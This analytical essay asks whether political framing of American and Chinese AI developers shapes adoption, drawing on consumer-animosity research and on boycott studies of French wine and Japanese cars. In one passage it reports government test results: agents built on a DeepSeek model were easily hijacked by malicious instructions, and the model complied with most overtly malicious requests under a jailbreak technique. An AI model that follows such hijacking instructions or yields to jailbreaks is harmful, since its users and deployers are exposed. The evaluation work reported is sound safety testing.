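# Does the geopolitical framing of AI developers affect where frontier AI spreads?

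## The question and the terms it uses

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and those close behind them. Most of it comes from companies in the United States and China. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Politicians and journalists often present these companies as representatives of their home states in a race between nations. If people avoid a model because of the state behind it, this framing may affect the diffusion of frontier AI, meaning its spread through a population of users, firms or countries. Or people may ignore the politics and choose whatever is cheapest, works best or is legal where they live.

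In the United States, companies are adopting Chinese AI models despite official warnings. In April 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees opened an investigation into the rental platform Airbnb and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor. Both companies had built products on Chinese models, which the chairs called "Chinese Communist AI models" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). In a July letter to the delivery company DoorDash, the chairs granted that such models can offer competitive capabilities at lower cost (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that by November American firms, from startups to the Fortune 500, were increasingly adopting them.

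Chan and O'Brien (2026) spoke to some adopters for *Meet the American techies who don't care*. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which runs the Firefox browser, moved many of his daily tasks to Moonshot's Kimi K3 within days of its release in July 2026. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina, said that the vast majority of people do not need the best American models and “need something good enough”.

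The political language may have an effect even if American use of Chinese models is growing fast. People who have already switched are the ones least likely to mind, and use could still be well below the level it would have reached without that language. Only a comparison can show whether the language has held use back.

### Framing, stigma, hostility and boycott

Geopolitical framing means presenting an AI developer mainly as an agent or asset of a state, in rivalry with others. The phrase "Chinese Communist AI models" is a clear example because it presents the software of Alibaba or Moonshot as an extension of the ruling party. Chinese media also use geopolitical framing. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) reported the view of Chinese industry experts that the inquiry reflected American worry about losing technological hegemony. Framing can also be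 deliberate policy. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), a bill that Congress advanced in September 2026 would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Simply stating that DeepSeek is a Chinese company is much weaker than any of these. That statement is an origin label, which gives the nationality of an AI system and can be varied in an experiment while the system stays the same.

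Political stigma is reluctance to use a product, or to be seen using it, because of the state that people associate with it. A company that fears its customers' reaction might use a Chinese model and keep quiet about it, so stigma would change what the company discloses but not what it uses. Anysphere may be an example. Quartz reported that the company admitted building Composer 2, a coding model in its Cursor product, on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but software firms have many ordinary reasons not to name their suppliers. Disclosing the use of a Chinese model can also draw political scrutiny. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was “relying a lot” on Alibaba's Qwen, and six months later the House chairs cited that remark as their main cause for concern, according to Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of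 Chinese AI models* (2026).

Consumer animosity is hostility toward a particular country, arising from past or present conflict, that makes people less willing to buy its products. *The animosity model of foreign product purchase* (Klein, Ettenson and Morris, 1998) found that this effect is independent of how buyers judge the products' quality. Consumer ethnocentrism is the belief that buying foreign products is wrong, whichever country they come from. The two are easy to confuse in surveys because both lead people to say they avoid American or Chinese goods. *Us Versus Them, or Us Versus Everyone* (Klein, 2002) used American consumers' views of Japan to distinguish them, and found that animosity was associated with choices between foreign products, while ethnocentrism was associated with choices between domestic and foreign ones.

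The same test works for AI. A Dane who is angry about President Trump's designs on Greenland, a Danish territory, might switch from ChatGPT to a chatbot from the French company Mistral. That would be animosity, because the replacement is also foreign. Rejecting Mistral too and using only a Danish model would be ethnocentrism. In the nearest real case, the number of Danes using Vivaldi, a Norwegian-Icelandic web browser, doubled in a year, according to Yeni Şafak's *Danes seek local tech platforms amid US tensions over Greenland*. That looks more like animosity than ethnocentrism, although Vivaldi also appeals to people who care about privacy.

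A country-of-origin effect is a change in how people judge a product, caused by information about where it comes from. It requires no hostility and can be favourable. *Advancing the country image construct* credits a 1965 study by Schooler with first demonstrating that consumers rate identical products differently when only the country of origin differs. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) ran a similar test with AI in *The persuasive power of large language models*. They told 403 American adults that a chatbot was either American or Chinese, but everyone talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before the conversation, the Chinese label lowered trust in the chatbot's benevolence and integrity, which the psychologists call human-like trust, but did not change trust in its competence.

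A boycott is an organised or shared refusal to buy, meant to punish or put pressure on the seller or its country. In the standard definition, which Makarem and Jae (2016) take from a 1985 paper by Friedman, somebody organises the refusal by urging individual consumers not to make selected purchases, in order to achieve a goal. QuitGPT, a campaign against ChatGPT that grew after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in early 2026, fits this definition well. It recommended alternatives including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which are also American (Euronews, 2026). A boycott of an AI company therefore need not involve hostility to a foreign country. Users who do feel such hostility may also avoid a product privately, without joining a boycott.

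### Three ways of using a model

How much politics can influence people's choice of model depends partly on how they access it. A chatbot app sends what the user types to servers the developer controls. According to its privacy policy, cited by Quartz, DeepSeek stores personal data in China. The app also carries the developer's name, so a colleague who sees it in use can recognise it, and analysts can count its downloads. Governments can ban an app with fairly ordinary tools, by ordering app stores to remove it or network operators to block the service.

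An API is an interface through which software sends requests to a model run on someone else's servers. Who can see the data depends on who runs those servers. A company might send its requests to DeepSeek in China, or to Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which all offer DeepSeek's models on their own clouds. Amazon promises in its marketing that it does not share customer data with the models' developers. People who use the software usually cannot tell which model is answering them, though the company that wrote the software and the cloud provider know. A government that wanted to stop companies from using a developer's models through APIs would have to impose rules on the cloud providers as well as block the developer's own service.

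Users can download a model only if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can copy its trained parameters (its weights) and run it on their own machines. A closed model is available only through a service that its developer runs or licenses. Most Chinese models are open, while the frontier models of OpenAI and Anthropic are closed, so a model's country of origin tends to correlate with how it can be used. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), and both Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. The committees accepted that a company that hosts a model in the United States is much less likely to send its users' data directly to China.

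Because the models are free to download, spending figures reveal little about how widely companies use them. A firm can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into another product, and the next buyer may never learn where it came from. This also weakens bans. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work. Congress could do that, but nobody can recall copies already on private machines around the world.

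One would expect stigma to affect apps most, because users know whose product they are using and send it their own data. App figures are also the easiest to collect, but they can be badly misleading about other kinds of AI use. The five most-used AI services in one American ranking cited by Quartz were all American, but in the same month Chinese models held seven of the top ten places on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy API access.

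### From framing to market share

If geopolitical framing affects where frontier AI spreads, it presumably does so in steps. People hear a developer described as an arm of a rival state, and their attitudes change. This changes what they intend to use, then what they actually use, and the individual changes add up to a difference in market share. The effect can shrink at every step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 users and framing makes 40 of them distrust it, but only 10 decide to leave and 5 actually do. A newspaper could truthfully report 40 per cent distrust, while use fell by 5 per cent, or not at all if a price cut brought in 5 new users the same month.

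Research on ordinary goods shows shrinkage of this sort. *A Meta-Analysis of Country-of-Origin Effects* (Peterson and Jolibert, 1995) pooled 69 independent studies and found that country of origin explained, on average, .30 of the variation in people's judgments of quality and reliability and .19 of the variation in their intentions to buy. Effects were larger when origin was the only information participants had and when they judged written descriptions rather than actual products. An experiment that tells people little about a chatbot except its nationality will therefore probably find a larger effect than nationality has on someone who has used the chatbot for a month.

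Stronger feelings do not guarantee action either. *Why we Boycott* examined a boycott of a multinational firm that had closed factories. Consumers who found the closures egregious were more likely to take part, yet only a minority of them did. In January 2026, at the height of the Greenland dispute, the most downloaded app in Denmark was UdenUSA, which helps shoppers identify and avoid American goods. Euronews (2026) reported that ChatGPT was second. The chart doesn't show whether the same Danes downloaded both.

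Real changes in use may barely change market share. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) cites Sensor Tower data showing that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 per cent on 28 February 2026, to nearly four times the usual number. The loss to OpenAI depends on how many people normally uninstall the app and how many of those who left come back. In Denmark, the Vivaldi browser doubled while Google's Chrome remained dominant. A browser that goes from 1 user in 100 to 2 in 100 has doubled but still has a small share of the market.

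### Rival explanations

Low use of Chinese AI in a country, or high use, can have causes that have nothing to do with how anyone describes the developers. A study that wants to credit framing has to rule out at least these:

- Price. Meinhold compared a “handful of cents” per million output tokens (the fragments of text by which developers bill) with $30 to $50 for American models. List prices can deceive, however. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a September 2025 study by the US standards agency, found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best to reach similar performance.
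- Quality. In NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers put that Chinese model, released in June 2026, roughly level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. Someone who passes over it for a newer American model may just want the better one.
- Language. People favour a model that works well in their own language, and the same model can behave quite differently from one language to another. NIST found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.
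- Legal access. An access restriction is a legal or company rule that stops people in some places from using a model, whatever they prefer. An export control, a government rule limiting the sale of goods or technology to foreign buyers, can have the same result. In 2026 American export controls kept Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for more than two weeks, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 not long after the controls began, as Chan and O'Brien noted. A customer who moved to GLM-5.2 at that point may have had no opinion about either government.
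- Data-protection duties. A bank may have a legal duty to control where its customers' data goes, which rules out an app that stores data in China. If the same bank is happy to run a Chinese model on its own servers, hostility is a poor explanation for its refusal of the app.
- Preinstallation. Huawei and Tencent build AI into smartphones and other devices. Somebody who uses the assistant that came with a phone has chosen a phone.

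Legal access is an awkward item on this list because framing may have caused the restriction. Legislators who regard a developer as an enemy asset can ban its models, which reduces use even if users want the models as much as before. It would be a mistake to read low use in such a country as popular dislike, but excluding the country from the analysis would hide one of the ways framing could matter most.

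### Security judgments and hostility

People also avoid models because of evidence that the models are unsafe, and usage data can't distinguish these people from those who dislike the country a model comes from. NIST's September 2025 announcement contains both kinds of reason. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions designed to derail them. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to get round the models' safeguards, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. A developer choosing a model for a customer-service agent would have good reason to act on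 these results.

In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went much further, calling the Chinese systems “adversary AI” and saying the results showed why “relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted”. The tests covered three models from one Chinese company, so they can't support a conclusion about foreign AI in general, which also includes models from the French company Mistral.

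A security judgment differs from plain hostility to China in that it should change with the evidence. In July 2026, NIST found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, although the model's safeguards still allowed help with developing cyber exploits. Someone concerned about hijacked agents should therefore worry less about GLM-5.2 than about DeepSeek's older models, and someone concerned about data going to China should worry somewhat less when the weights run on a server in Ohio.

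The distinction is harder to make when nobody has tested the models. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, called US government testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic" and recalled that CAISI tested the newly released DeepSeek-R1 in less than a week, but the findings then went unused inside the government. A buyer without test results may judge a model by its developer's nationality. This isn't necessarily prejudice, since the developer's government may be able to demand data or cut off a service. Europeans have begun to reason this way about the United States. After the interruption to Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) described a growing sense abroad that dependence on American technology is a strategic vulnerability, and noted that Germany, France and the Netherlands had already moved Microsoft off public-sector infrastructure.

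## How political hostility could change which AI people use

Much of the research on political hostility and shopping goes back to one survey of Chinese people's attitudes to Japanese goods. Klein and colleagues ran it in Nanjing, where Japanese troops massacred Chinese civilians in 1937. Tian (2010), in *Buy or Boycott?*, reports a sample of 244 adults and a response rate of 50 per cent. The questions covered Japanese goods in general and cars, cameras, refrigerators and other products. Jin and Furukawa (2006), in *Modified Animosity Model*, report that more than 60 per cent of respondents had medium or strong negative feelings towards Japan. They also warn that recruiting people on the street may have biased the sample, which was 69 per cent women.

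In the animosity model, hostility towards a country and consumer ethnocentrism both make people less willing to buy its products, while a high opinion of the products' quality makes them more willing. Hostility doesn't affect that opinion, so someone hostile to Japan can believe that Toyota makes the best cars and still refuse to buy one. Klein and colleagues tested the model with structural equation modelling, which estimates the strength of several links at once. The data supported the model, and animosity reduced buying even after accounting for ethnocentrism.

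Kea and Phau's *Examining the Role of Hybrid Products in a Consumer Animosity Setting* reports a later survey of 435 people in the same city, half of them students and half the students' parents. Someone one standard deviation angrier than average was about 0.45 standard deviations less willing to buy Japanese products, with ethnocentrism and quality judgments held constant (path coefficient −.45).

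That figure probably overstates how much hostility changes what people buy. Nobody checked what the respondents actually bought, and the willingness scale, which Kea and Phau adapted from the 1998 study, includes items about feeling guilty over buying Japanese products and not liking to own them. Somebody who hates Japan will agree with those items almost by definition, so the scale partly measures hostility a second time.

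Kea and Phau also asked about hybrid products, such as goods with a Japanese brand that are made in China. An American app built on a Chinese model is a similar hybrid. Angrier people were less willing to buy both hybrids and Japanese products. The path coefficient from animosity to willingness to buy was −.34 for hybrids and −.45 for Japanese products. The difference was not statistically significant, so Kea and Phau concluded that the Chinese connection had not weakened the effect of animosity. But average willingness to buy was higher for hybrids, at 4.1 compared with 2.9 for Japanese products, which may be encouraging for sellers of hybrids.

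### Hostility and judged quality

Later research has weakened the claim that hostility doesn't affect how people judge quality. Huang, Phau and Lin (2010), in *Consumer animosity, economic hardship, and normative influence*, sent questionnaires home with schoolchildren across Taiwan for an adult to complete, and got 456 back. Animosity lowered intentions to buy products from mainland China and Japan, but it was also related to how people judged the products' quality. *Consequences of Consumer Animosity* (2016), a meta-analysis, concluded that animosity reduces willingness to buy partly by lowering quality judgments.

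Only a small part of animosity's effect on willingness to buy seems to run through judged quality. *Acting on anger* pooled 43 samples from 18 countries and found that animosity had a correlation of −.63 with willingness to buy, compared with −.23 with judged quality. In a model that also included ethnocentrism, the total effect of animosity on willingness was −.47, and about an eighth of that (−.06) ran through quality. The original claim was too strong but roughly right. One weakness of this evidence is that 31 of the 43 samples asked only about a country's products in general, and it is easier to reject "Japanese products" in a questionnaire than to give up a particular camera.

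The same meta-analysis found a stronger negative link between animosity and willingness to buy in individualist countries (−.75) than in collectivist ones (−.54), and experiments in the United States and China found the same pattern. If the same holds for AI, an American who is angry at China should be more likely to avoid Chinese AI than an equally angry Chinese person is to avoid American AI.

Whether hostility toward a country lowers people's opinion of its products may depend on the emotion involved. *Beyond anger* separated anger from fear, on the theory that anger makes people want to retaliate, while fear makes them keep their distance and think worse of the product. *Why consumer animosity reduces product quality perceptions* (Antonetti, Manika and Katsikeas, 2019) added contempt and disgust. Among Chinese consumers judging Japan, these two emotions accounted for all the effects on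 perceived quality, avoidance and negative word of mouth. Anger and fear no longer mattered when the analysis included contempt and disgust.

It is unclear whether hostility toward a country would lower people's opinion of the quality of its AI. People give chatbots private information, so fear of the country behind one could easily become a belief that the product is unsafe, which is a judgment about quality. But Antonetti and colleagues also point out that people may see a threatening country as competent, and therefore able to make good products. Politicians who call China a formidable rival in AI are partly telling voters that Chinese AI is good. This would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that the Chinese label did not change trust in a chatbot's competence. Software developers are a different case because they can test a model on their own tasks.

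### Why anyone joins a boycott

During anti-Japanese demonstrations in China in 2005, young protesters carried Japanese cameras and video cameras. Jin and Furukawa mention this as a sign that many Chinese people keep their feelings about Japan separate from their shopping. An economist would consider the protesters' behavior sensible and would look for an explanation of why other people boycott.

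*The Boycott Puzzle* (John and Klein, 2003) describes two reasons not to join a boycott. The first is the small-agent problem. If a chatbot has 100 million users and one leaves, nobody at the company will notice. The second is free riding. If enough other people leave to change the company's behaviour, a person who stayed gets the result they wanted and keeps the chatbot. John and Klein note that individuals seem to have little or no motive to participate, yet boycotts happen. To explain this, they list the motives people might have and build them into an economic model.

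People may boycott because they overestimate their own influence, or because boycotting makes them feel better about themselves or spares them guilt, whether or not it works. The survey of the factory-closure boycott described earlier found evidence for both motives. Among its 1,216 respondents, those who believed that boycotts are effective were more likely to take part, as were those who expected to feel better or avoid guilt by doing so. Respondents also overestimated how many others were boycotting. Only 16 per cent were, but the average respondent estimated 27 per cent and the average boycotter 40 per cent. People with higher estimates were more likely to have joined.

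Tian's own research suggests that hostility has no effect without such motives. It examined Chinese consumers' attitudes to France after protesters disrupted the Olympic torch relay in Paris in 2008. Animosity lowered their intentions to buy French brands only through their motives for boycotting, and the quality of French goods played little part. The study surveyed intentions, so it can't establish the order in which the feelings arose. Still, if Tian is right, a person who dislikes China but sees no point in boycotting DeepSeek will keep using it.

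### Cost, substitutes and visibility

Boycotts are easier to join when they require little sacrifice. In the factory-closure survey, people who often bought the firm's food were less likely to boycott it. Of the 1,108 usable responses, 180 came from boycotters. The researchers estimated from their results that greater outrage would have raised that number to 261, and a smaller personal sacrifice would have raised it to 230. Both changes together would have raised it to 339, a larger increase than the two separate increases combined, so the two effects reinforce each other.

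Chatbots are among the easiest products to boycott. A user can open a free rival within a minute and loses little except saved conversations and a few habits. A company that uses a model through an API may need to change only a few lines of code to switch, but it then has to check that its product still works. Switching takes the most work for a company that has adapted a downloaded model to its own data, because it would have to adapt the new model too.

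The available substitutes differ too. An American who rejects DeepSeek's app can choose among several American chatbots that are at least as good, but a company that wants an open-weight model has fewer good American options. Hostility can still matter without a domestic substitute. Research that Tian reviews found that Dutch people's animosity towards Germany affected their views of German products even where no Dutch brand was available.

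Boycotts also depend on whether other people can see what someone buys. Jin and Furukawa surveyed people in five Chinese cities, asking 1,000 who owned or planned to buy a car about cars and 1,000 women about cosmetics. They added social norms to the animosity model, meaning whether the people around a respondent disapproved of Japanese products. With norms included, the respondent's own animosity had no significant direct effect on willingness to buy in either group. The path coefficient from norms to willingness to buy was −.57 for cars and −.24 for cosmetics, which are much less visible to others. One student they interviewed in Changchun said that a visiting friend who owned a Japanese phone had looked frightened and asked whether the students there were radical.

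The comparison between cars and cosmetics is hard to interpret because cars cost far more and only women answered the questions about cosmetics. Jin and Furukawa could not tell which difference was responsible. They also measured norms partly by asking whether people nearby wanted to buy Japanese cars, which may reflect how good the cars are. Norms and quality judgments were so closely correlated (−.77 for cars) that they are hard to separate statistically.

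If visibility does matter, political hostility would probably affect chatbots less than products used in public, such as cars, because most people use a chatbot alone on a phone or laptop. A model that runs behind an API is even harder for others to notice. Someone might refuse a free downloadable model for reasons of conscience, but could hardly expect to put pressure on anyone, since the developer loses no revenue. Social pressure can return if somebody makes the use public.

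### A simple model of choice

A small piece of mathematics helps to show how stigma, quality and price could combine. Suppose people choose between one Chinese and one American AI model. Let d stand for the Chinese model's advantage in quality and price, and s for the political stigma attached to it, both on a common scale of how much people value a product. The Chinese model's share of users is then:

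share = 1/(1 + exp(−(d − s)))

Economists call this a logit model and often use it for choices between products. It allows for differences in taste that an observer can't see, so a slightly better product gets slightly more than half of the users instead of all. When d and s are equal, each AI model gets half.

The following numbers are illustrative. Without stigma, an advantage of d = 0.405 gives the Chinese model 60 per cent of users. Stigma of s = 0.5 turns that advantage into a disadvantage of 0.095, and the share falls to about 48 per cent. The Chinese model drops from first place to second, although its quality and price have not changed.

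The developer could try to win those users back with a lower price. Suppose the value people get from a model falls one for one as the logarithm of its price rises. Dividing the price by r then adds ln(r) to d. To cancel stigma of 0.5, r must be e^0.5, or about 1.65, so a $1.00 price would have to fall to about 61 cents. If people were twice as sensitive to price, 78 cents would be enough. If they were half as sensitive, it would need to be 37 cents.

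The same stigma has very different effects depending on how close the contest was to begin with:

| Share without stigma | Share with s = 0.5 | Share with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4% |
| 60% | 48% | 36% |
| 95% | 92% | 87% |

When s is 0.5, a Chinese model that starts with 95 per cent of users loses about 3 percentage points. One that starts with 10 per cent loses about 4 points, which is more than a third of its users. Stigma could therefore be hard to detect in a market that Chinese models dominate, even if people there feel it as strongly as people elsewhere.

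Chinese services are often cheaper than American ones by much more than a factor of 1.65. This existing price gap is already part of d and may keep the Chinese model well ahead, but the model's share would be even higher without the stigma. If a developer's chatbot and its rivals are all free, the developer can't offset stigma by cutting its price unless it pays people to use its product.

### Trading hostility against price

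The calculation assumes that people will accept a product from a country they dislike if the discount is large enough. Peng Cui, Wajda and Hu (2012), in *Consumer animosity and product choice*, tested this with conjoint analysis, in which participants evaluated products that varied in price and country of origin, and researchers worked out how much of one feature made up for the other. Participants were willing to trade price against animosity. In an accompanying survey, animosity had more influence on willingness to buy when people strongly disliked the country.

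Jin and Furukawa interviewed a student from Changchun who had bought a phone from the Japanese company NEC because it was cheap during a promotion. Classmates kept remarking on it, and the student expected to buy a brand from another country next time. The discount had outweighed the stigma when the student bought the phone, but it didn't make up for the months of comments afterwards. Someone who tries a cheap Chinese chatbot at home will probably hear fewer such comments.

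Tian cites research in which Americans from the South and the North were willing to pay extra to buy from their own region. The products included internet access and mobile phone service, which are more like an AI subscription than cars are. However, the three samples were small, and two consisted of students.

These results make a trade-off between hostility and price plausible, but they can't tell us the value of s for AI. A stigma of 0.5 might be far too high for a programmer in Jakarta and far too low for a member of Congress. People also differ in how readily they make the trade. Wang, He and Li found in *Animosity and willingness to buy foreign products* that materialism weakened the effect of economic grievances against Japan on Chinese consumers' willingness to buy.

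### What the model leaves out

Some people would refuse a Chinese model at any price, but the formula applies the same stigma to everyone. Suppose that 20 per cent of users refuse outright and the other 80 per cent don't care at all. The Chinese model then gets 60 per cent of the 80 per cent, which is 48 per cent of everyone, the same as before. A price cut now has less effect, because it can only attract people who don't refuse. To get back to 60 per cent overall, the developer would have to win three quarters of them, which in this example means halving the price instead of cutting it by 39 per cent. The model could never get more than 80 per cent of users at any price. A forecaster can't distinguish these two situations from a single market share, and would also need to see how users respond when prices change.

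Stigma can also depend on who else uses a chatbot. If a Chinese chatbot becomes common in an office, using it there attracts less comment, which makes it easier for the next person to start. If prominent users begin to leave, using it can attract more comment, which can lead others to stop. The formula treats s as fixed, so it would underestimate both the growth and the decline in use.

Stigma also changes over time. *The longitudinal effects of a two‐dimensional consumer animosity* compared 139 shoppers in Japan at the height of a dispute with China with 157 surveyed six months later. Animosity lowered willingness to buy Chinese products during the dispute but not afterwards. The samples were small, so the second survey could have missed a modest remaining effect. Even so, a study of AI use in the week after a scandal or a ban may find much more stigma than one a few months later.

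For some people, s is negative. A European who is angrier at Washington than at Beijing may see it as an advantage that a model isn't American. Someone who distrusts both governments may choose Mistral, but the formula covers only two products. It also assumes that both are legally available.

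## What past boycotts did to sales

In early 2003, the French government tried to stop the United States from invading Iraq, and many Americans, including the Fox News presenter Bill O'Reilly, called for a boycott of French wine. Supermarket scanners recorded what shoppers bought, so researchers didn't have to rely on what people said they would do. Two groups of economists used scanner data from the same company but disagreed about whether the boycott had any effect.

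### French wine in 2003

Chavis and Leslie (2009), in *Consumer boycotts*, concluded that the US boycott of French wine over the Iraq war reduced sales. In the 2006 version of their study, they used sales from supermarkets and other general stores in Boston, Houston, Los Angeles and San Diego to estimate that Americans bought 13 per cent less French wine over the first six months after the war began.

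Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz (2007), in *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003*, found no effect on sales. Their data covered large supermarket chains in 64 American markets over 22 four-week periods from September 2001 to May 2003. French wine's share of wine revenue fell by almost a fifth, from 3.11 per cent in the four periods before the boycott to 2.55 per cent in the four boycott periods, from late January to mid-May. But the earlier periods included Christmas and New Year, when Americans buy far more French wine, and its share was already shrinking before anyone proposed a boycott.

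To separate these influences, the economists started from an equation in earlier work by Frank Vannerson:

W = α + β₁B + β₂H + β₃T + ε

W is the French share of revenue in a given period, and α is its starting level. B equals 1 during the boycott and 0 at other times, H does the same for the holidays, and T counts the periods to capture a steady trend. β₁ is the effect of the boycott, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. Without H and T, β₁ is −0.585 percentage points. With them, it is −0.007, which is practically zero. Ashenfelter and colleagues also analysed nearly 4,700 individual wines, 923 of them French, and again found no fall after allowing for the holidays and the trend.

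The estimate is zero, with a standard error of 0.117, so the data are also compatible with a fall or rise of about 8 per cent in the French share.

The result also depends on which weeks count as the boycott. Chavis and Leslie used the first eight weeks after the war began in March. When Ashenfelter and colleagues used almost the same weeks in the equation above, the French share was 0.305 points lower than expected. This is about a tenth of its average level, not far from 13 per cent. They thought these were the wrong weeks, because newspapers were already discussing the boycott in mid-February and French wine had sold unusually well between late January and late February. Some opponents of the war were buying it in protest, and may have needed less in April. Once they allowed for the holidays, the fall over the eight weeks was not statistically significant in the data on individual wines.

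The two groups' findings are therefore closer than their conclusions. French wine probably sold less than expected in the spring, but extra sales in February may have made up for the shortfall. Only Chavis and Leslie have data beyond May, so the other group can't rule out a loss later in the year.

Wherever the public is divided, some people may buy boycotted goods in protest. Americans disagreed about the Iraq war in 2003, and one Navy veteran in Connecticut bought a case of French wine to support the French position. By contrast, when Danes boycotted French goods in 1995 over nuclear tests in the South Pacific, every political party signed a letter of protest and a major retail chain refused to stock French products. Ashenfelter and colleagues review research that found French wine's market share in Denmark fell, even after allowing for season and trend.

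### Products that only sound French

In *French Roast*, Pandya and Venkatesan (2016) studied American supermarket brands that shoppers wrongly took for French imports, such as TRESemmé shampoo and a beer called Raison d'Être. Actual French goods can lose sales for reasons unrelated to politics, such as higher transport costs, but the quarrel with France could hurt these American brands only by changing how shoppers felt about France. The researchers used sales records because consumer surveys are “typically inconsistent with actual behavior”, a remark quoted in UVA Today's *Study Tracks U.S. Boycott of French-Sounding Products During 2003 Iraq War*.

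The study covered more than 1,100 supermarkets and up to 8,000 brands. It compared each brand's share of a store's sales with its share in the same store and week of 2002, which also controls for seasonal peaks. French-sounding brands lost more share in weeks when the media covered the dispute more heavily, and in areas where more of the shoppers were US citizens.

The loss was small. According to UVA Darden, Venkatesan's business school, the brands' market share was 0.4 per cent lower on average at the height of the dispute. The school also puts that week's loss at $43 million, but a 0.4 per cent loss would be that large only if French-sounding brands normally sold almost $11 billion of goods a week. One of the two figures is probably wrong or badly labelled.

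Hostility to China has also affected businesses with little connection to the Chinese government. Proffen and Jürgensmeier (2024), in *Do political conflicts influence daily consumption choices?*, used location data from more than 11 million smartphones to estimate daily visits to over 194,500 American restaurants. When media reports about US-China relations became more negative, visits to Chinese restaurants fell compared with visits to other restaurants. Visits to other foreign restaurants fell too, while traditional American ones gained customers. This pattern fits ethnocentrism better than animosity towards China alone. If Americans choose AI in the same way, the French company Mistral could also lose some American users when US-China relations worsen.

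### Japanese cars in China after 2012

The largest well-documented boycott effect comes from the Chinese car market. In 2012 the Japanese government bought three disputed islands in the East China Sea, called the Senkaku in Japan and the Diaoyu in China. Over five weeks that summer, Chinese protesters held more than 377 demonstrations in 208 cities, and some vandalised Japanese cars and dealerships. State-controlled media covered boycott calls prominently, although the government never explicitly endorsed a boycott.

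Weiss, Barwick and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial Casualties*, used the registration records of every new passenger car in China from 2009 to 2015, about 100 million cars. The market share of Japanese brands dropped by nearly half immediately after the protests, and was down by nearly a quarter on average over the years to 2015. They estimate that Japanese brands had lost 1.1 million car sales by the end of 2013, worth nearly 200 billion yuan.

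The comparison group was other brands sold in China. Japanese brands had followed much the same trend in the months before August 2012, so they were probably not already declining for some other reason. Their share of the American market also stayed stable that autumn, so a problem with the cars probably did not cause the drop in China.

This comparison may still somewhat exaggerate the loss, because people who gave up on Toyota mostly bought other brands, which raised the sales of the comparison group. If Japanese brands fall from 25 to 20 per cent of a market and their rivals rise from 75 to 80, the Japanese brands lose a fifth of their share, but their sales relative to their rivals' fall by a quarter. The same problem affects studies of AI market shares, since users who leave one chatbot usually move to another.

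The boycott was still hurting Japanese car brands three years later, whereas sales of French-sounding groceries had recovered in as little as a week. Weiss and colleagues point out that the island dispute stayed tense until the end of 2014, and that buyers may have feared further protests. A new car is expensive, and somebody might smash its windows if it was parked on the street. The boycott may also have introduced buyers to Chinese and German brands that they continued to prefer.

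The average loss was 28 per cent, but in some cities Japanese brands lost more than 65 per cent of their share, and losses were larger where people had demonstrated. *Consumer Boycotts, Country of Origin, and Product Competition* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai and Nanjing. It found the largest effect in Nanjing, the site of the 1937 massacre, and the smallest in Beijing, where local agencies had discouraged demonstrations. An earlier abstract of the same research, *Boycott and Demand Spillovers Related to Country-of-Origin* (2018), reported that the Japanese brands' share fell by nearly 60 per cent.

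Four cities are too few to show that memories of the war explain Nanjing's result. Across 266 cities, Weiss and colleagues found no link between wartime history and the size of the loss, but the Rotman School of Management describes research that found larger effects in counties with more people born before 1936. It is still unclear whether old grievances strengthen a boycott. There is better evidence that local protest is associated with larger losses.

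Sun and colleagues found that sales of better Japanese cars fell as much as sales of worse ones, and that it made no difference where a car was built. Joint ventures in China built most of these cars, so Chinese workers stood to lose from the boycott too. According to the research described by Rotman, sales fell less for models with less recognisably Japanese names, and did not fall at all for a local brand created by a Japanese joint venture. Japanese companies' advertising also became less effective during the boycott, while their foreign rivals' advertising became more effective.

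### Why trade figures show so little

By contrast, Davis and Meunier (2011), in *Business as Usual?*, found that negative political events had not hurt American or Japanese trade or investment, even in wine and cars. They looked closely at tensions between the United States and France and between China and Japan. They argue that governments, firms and consumers have already sunk so much into existing arrangements that a diplomatic quarrel is rarely reason enough to change them.

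Heilmann (2016), in *Does political conflict hurt trade?*, did find losses. Some of the estimates use the synthetic control method, which compares the boycotting country's imports with those of a weighted mix of other countries. The weights are chosen so that the two match closely before the boycott, and any gap afterwards is the estimated effect. Over one year, Denmark lost 18.8 per cent of its trade with the countries that boycotted it over a newspaper's cartoons of the prophet Muhammad. Japan lost 2.7 per cent of its trade with China after the island dispute, and American imports from France fell by 1.7 per cent in 2003.

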